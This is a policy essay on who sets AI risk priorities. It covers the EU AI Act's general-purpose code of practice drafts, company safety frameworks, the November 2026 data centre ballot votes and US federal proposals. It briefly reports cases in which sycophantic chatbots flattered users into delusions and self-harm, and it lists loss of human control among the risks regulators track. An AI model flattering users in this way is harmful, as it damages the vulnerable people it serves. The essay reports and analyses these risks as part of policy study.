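Some weights conflict even when people are clear about them. Suppose 1,000 people in one town each face an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of death, while in another town two people each face a 1 in 2 chance and nobody else faces any. The expected number of deaths is one in both towns. The first arrangement is much fairer, but it has about an 8 percent chance of killing more than two people, which is impossible in the second. Hammitt cites a proof by Ralph Keeney that a preference for sharing risk equally is incompatible with an aversion to large death tolls. Citizens who want both have to decide which matters more, because expert estimates can't settle that question.

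Officials may also abandon a formula after building it. To divide its clean-up budget, the US Department of Energy developed a model that combined health risks, costs, and social, economic and political effects. The National Research Council's *Ranking Hazardous-Waste Sites for Remedial Action* (1994) reports that the department had decided not to use the model by the time reviewers finished analysing it.

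### When the public worries about a small risk

In *Trouble in Happyville*, Portney (1992) imagined a town of 1,000 adults who all believe a natural substance in their water causes cancer. Ten of the world's best risk assessors test the substance and find no evidence that it does. The residents distrust officials and remain frightened, and each would truly pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. Portney asked his readers whether the yearly benefit of removing it was $1 million, zero or something in between.

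Salanié and Treich (2009) show in *Regulation in Happyville* that even a director who trusts only the experts may choose to treat the water, because residents act on what they believe. Suppose each resident spends $600 a year on bottled water, and treating the supply would cost $400 per resident. If the residents trusted the treated water and went back to the tap, they would each save $200, even though the treatment prevented no cancers.

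It also matters who pays. Portney asked whether those who answered $1 million would make a company pay $1 million a year in damages if it had put the harmless substance there. Letting frightened people spend their own money is easier to defend than charging somebody else. A national AI budget is closer to charging somebody else, since money spent reassuring one group can't be used to protect another.

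HM Treasury recommended trying cheaper steps first, such as giving people impartial information or involving them in the decision. If people were still worried, officials could ask them whether the spending was justified, perhaps showing them what else the money could do. If they still accepted the cost, their concern might be a legitimate reason to spend more than the benchmark, with periodic reviews in case opinion changed.

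The Treasury relied mainly on people with the skills to measure cause, effect and probability to judge whether a concern is valid. That is reasonable for a claim that a chemical causes cancer, but less so for a complaint that one group bears a risk while another gets the benefit, which the Treasury's guidance lists as a common source of concern.

Few disputes about AI resemble Happyville, because AI experts seldom agree with one another. The Treasury's guidance suggests research as the obvious first step when a danger is unknown but potentially high and people are worried. A government could therefore pay for tests of whether AI systems can escape human control, even if it has not decided whether the public or the sceptical experts are right.

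### When the public overlooks a large risk

People can also worry too little. *Regulating an agent with different beliefs* finds that in many situations the best change in policy depends on how far people's beliefs are from the regulator's, whichever way they err. For example, homeowners who have never heard of radon won't test for it, so a regulator may have to require protection in new houses instead of relying on homeowners to test.

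HM Treasury recommended informing the public here too, but said that a government sometimes has to act before they agree. Its example was the law requiring front seat belts, which people came to accept after it took effect. It warned that acceptance is never guaranteed and that ministers should be ready to change or withdraw a measure.

Bias is the nearest AI example in the surveys, although Americans were as concerned about it as experts and only ranked it lower. A regulator could require companies to test hiring software for bias without waiting for the public to rank it higher. This would be most justified if the tests cost little and the regulator set a date to check whether they had reduced unfair rejections.

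## Who sets AI risk priorities in practice

Legislators, appointed experts, companies and voters each set priorities for some AI risks, usually without consulting the others. No single official divides a budget among all the risks. The decision processes differ in who lists the risks, whose concerns are included and who can overrule the result.

### The European Union's short list

Elected members of the European Parliament and ministers from the member states negotiated the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. They decided which uses of AI to ban, such as social scoring, and which to treat as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025) explains that the Act sorts risks into four levels, from unacceptable to minimal, but that general-purpose models, like those behind chatbots, fall outside this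 scheme.

For the most advanced of these models, the Act instead requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A systemic risk must be specific to those models' capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That definition could cover almost all of the Delphi study's list or very little of it, depending on how strictly one reads "specific".

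The legislators left the details to a code of practice. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code's safety chapter, and they published three drafts and a final version in eight months. The table shows how they treated some of the risks.

| Risk | First draft (Nov 2024) | Second draft (Dec 2024) | Third draft (Mar 2025) | Final code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
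| Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Discrimination | Required | Required | Optional | Must be considered |
| Privacy | Optional | Must be considered | Optional | Must be considered |
| Environment | Optional | Must be considered | Left out | Must be considered |

The first draft had a sixth required risk, the use of AI to automate AI research. The drafters then merged it into loss of human oversight.

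The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains how its drafters chose which risks to prioritise. They considered how quickly a harm could spread, whether it could be reversed, and whether a few people could cause a great deal of it. They also considered whether a developer could assess the risk and whether anyone had already shown how to do so. The last two criteria favour risks that AI companies already test for. None of the criteria covers whether the people exposed to a risk had agreed to it or how much they mind it.

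The biggest change came in the third draft, when the drafters removed discrimination from the required list. They thought such risks were "better addressed" by other parts of the AI Act or by the EU's laws on data protection, online services and digital markets, as quoted in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology.

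CDT found gaps in each of these laws. Suppose a general-purpose model judges people who write in a minority dialect more harshly, and a small company builds a product on it. If the product isn't in one of the Act's high-risk categories, the Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply. If it is, the company has to manage the risk but can't retrain the model and may know little about the training data. The online services law requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

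CDT also disputed the claim that discrimination is unrelated to advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. The drafters therefore couldn't rule out by definition that bias grows with capability, though one study of one dialect can't show that it generally does.

The 5Rights Foundation, Ada Lovelace Institute and others (2025) also protested, telling the Commission in *Civil society's urgent warning* that the draft made it optional for companies to investigate risks. They pointed out that representatives of the Act's legislators had written to the Commission with similar objections.

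The protests may have had some effect. Under the final text, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, companies are to draw on a long list of examples when they look for systemic risks, including discrimination, privacy, the environment, public mental health, economic security and the concentration of power. But a company can drop discrimination after considering it and deciding that it isn't specific to advanced capabilities, whereas it can't drop the four required risks, for which it must define measurable levels of danger. The final version therefore still distinguishes between systemic risks, although Torchio and Goodgeri wrote that it no longer does.

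In surveys, experts rank bias higher among AI's risks than the public does, yet here elected legislators named bias and discrimination in the Act's preamble, and appointed experts took them off the required list. The experts were interpreting a legal definition and deciding what a developer could usefully test, so they may not have considered bias a small harm. The effect on a company's priorities is still much the same as if they had.

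### What consultation changed

Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups, helped draft the code. They had chosen to join, usually on behalf of an organisation, so their comments don't show how the public would rank the risks. The final code lists surveys and interviews of lay people as one of eight ways for a company to gather information about risks, but a company can use literature reviews and expert panels instead.

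The participants also had unequal access. The European Commission planned separate workshops for model providers and for representatives of the member states. Torchio and Goodgeri cite the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which reported that industry had privileged access to meetings, and add that the US administration tried to influence the discussions. But they think the Commission ran most of the process skilfully, and that it became less open only around the time of the third draft.

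The Commission had the most power to overrule the drafters. Its AI Office noted in the second draft that the list of risks might belong in the office's own guidelines, because the legal definition applies to every provider, including those that don't sign the code. Companies could also refuse to sign, but they would then have to show another way that they were obeying the Act. By September 2025, only one of the largest companies had refused.

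The AI Office promised signatories a year of leniency for models released after 2 August 2025, so the list should start to matter more in late 2026. The code is due for review by 2027, and Torchio and Goodgeri want discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights added to its lists then.

### What the companies' frameworks cover

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote a safety framework before the EU's code existed. Each framework describes which capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The versions in force in 2025 overlapped a good deal. Anthropic set thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research. OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind covered similar risks and added harmful manipulation.

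None of them set a level of job loss or loneliness at which the company would hold back a model. In the Pew survey, more than half of American adults were highly concerned about each.

OpenAI's 2025 framework gives the clearest reasons for such a choice. To be tracked, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Job loss fails the last criterion if it happens gradually and governments can help those affected. It is also hard for a developer to measure in advance, because testing a model can show whether it helps a novice grow a dangerous virus but not how many accountants will lose their jobs next year.

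Loss of human connection, by contrast, depends partly on the company's decisions. Its designers choose whether a chatbot flatters people, claims to miss them or encourages them to see their friends. Torchio and Goodgeri mention cases in which conversations with sycophantic models led to delusions and self-harm. The company is in a better position than anyone else to prevent these harms.

The companies do work on jobs and emotional reliance outside their frameworks. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index, which tracks how people use its models for work, and Google has paid for training in AI skills. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people, in which those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests before releasing models. Adding that test could affect what OpenAI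 sells. Publishing data on jobs is useful to governments, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to act on bad findings.

The companies' lists have also influenced the EU's. According to the civil society letter, defenders of the third draft said compliance would be easy because the draft followed a kind of framework that "many companies are already using". The letter says, however, that all but one of the company frameworks the drafters cited failed to meaningfully address human rights or child abuse material. If regulators choose risks partly because companies already test for them, the companies' early choices become hard to change.

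The code now influences companies' priorities too. A company that signs it must cover all four required risks, whatever its own framework says, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of that framework. But the company still writes its own criteria for an acceptable risk. It must say whether outsiders influence its decision to release a model, and it may answer that they don't. O'Donovan and colleagues found that a majority of AI researchers thought the technology industry had too much influence over AI research priorities, although the question was about research in general, not safety.

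### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against the data centres in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026).

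Some of the results took effect directly, which survey results cannot do. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents removed the mayor and two commissioners who had backed the project.

Citizens had more control over this list than over the EU's or the companies'. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that citizens, not officials, introduced more than half of the measures. Opponents talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution, and Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds land use and local control. Taxes mattered as well. In Texas, where data centres were an issue in the state elections, a tax exemption for them may cost the state $3.3 billion, according to the research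 group Good Jobs First (cited in Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

AI researchers seldom share these worries. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked them for their single greatest worry about AI, 1.4 percent named its use of energy and resources and 1.3 percent named environmental harm. The Delphi panel was more concerned, and ranked environmental harm among the most likely catastrophes even with precautions. One member told Saeri and colleagues that large models would keep consuming energy and straining resources. The voters' priorities therefore seem to differ sharply from the researchers' but much less from the panel's.

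Even that comparison is rough. The London survey was more than two years old by the time of the votes. "Environment" also poorly describes what bothered many voters, since a higher electricity bill is a household expense. The Delphi panel was judging the chance of a catastrophe, which is not what people in Piqua were voting on.

The results also don't show how voters rank AI risks. Nobody asked these voters whether data centres worried them more than biological weapons. A town can refuse a data centre a building permit, but it can't test a model or regulate hiring software, so residents who feared all three could vote only on the data centre. Campaigners also presumably put measures on the ballot where they expected to win. The NBC exit poll that Stanciuc cites is better evidence of wider opinion. In that poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community,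 and 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The second question combined AI with data centres, so it doesn't show how many of those voters were thinking of electricity and how many of losing control of AI.

The votes fit the argument from consent because they gave a data centre's neighbours a veto over it. However, the developer can still build somewhere else. The veto then protects Piqua's water without reducing carbon emissions, and it may send the pollution to a town with less political influence. Mahoney notes that data centres are already more likely to be in communities of colour.

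State legislatures can often override or extend local rules. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas the same day, had campaigned for a moratorium on data centres until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 percent of planned US capacity, so developers would find statewide limits much harder to avoid than a ban in one city.

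### Whose ranking the federal proposals reflect

Two proposals in Washington start from quite different risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan for frontier AI companies that includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. These measures suit the dangers in the company frameworks and also address the race between developers, which the Delphi panel put among its most severe risks.

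The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. Its sponsors are deeply suspicious of AI companies and have put loss of control first among AI risks. Casar called the revolt against data centres "just the early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". He may be right, but a vote against a data centre because of electricity prices isn't a vote to ban superintelligence. The bill's order of priorities isn't based on the reasons voters gave in November.

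### Risks that fall between the lists

If different bodies handle different risks, they may not need to agree on a ranking. A town that votes on a data centre takes no money from the people who test models for biological weapons risks. The EU can regulate hiring software and weapons risks under separate parts of the same law. To that extent, dividing the work settles the conflict, with less effort than negotiating a common list.

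Having separate bodies works less well when they draw on the same scarce staff. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole AI Act team to 200. They also complained that nobody there was assigned to track where the technology was heading. Until the office has enough specialists, the four required risks have a clear advantage over others in getting staff time.

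Some risks also have no institution well suited to managing them. Labour ministries and unemployment insurance partly cover job loss, though neither controls how fast companies automate. Responsibility for the concentration of power is harder to assign. The Delphi panel ranked it fourth for severity, but the EU's code lists it only as an example for companies to consider, and a company is badly placed to judge whether its own success has made it too powerful. Competition authorities can act against a monopoly, but a few rival firms could hold enormous political influence without any of them being a monopoly.

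Racing between developers is harder still to address, because no single company can fix it, even though everyone involved can see the problem. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer who slows down for safety bears all the losses, while the benefit goes to society at large. Towns can't do much about it either. This is the best argument for national governments to set at least some priorities and to make agreements with each other, since a race can continue across borders.

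The Delphi panel also judged who should deal with each risk. For nearly all 24, the experts assigned high responsibility both to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and other affected people the most vulnerable but gave them at most moderate responsibility. These judgments are a sensible account of who has the power to act, but they don't make any one party responsible for acting first. If a company and a regulator are equally responsible for emotional dependence on chatbots, each can reasonably wait for the other.

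An easy partial remedy would be to require anyone who drops a risk from a list because others will cover it to name the responsible authority and get its agreement. For discrimination by general-purpose models, the EU code's drafters would have had to find a regulator with power over the model itself. If CDT is right, none of the laws they cited reliably gives a regulator that power.
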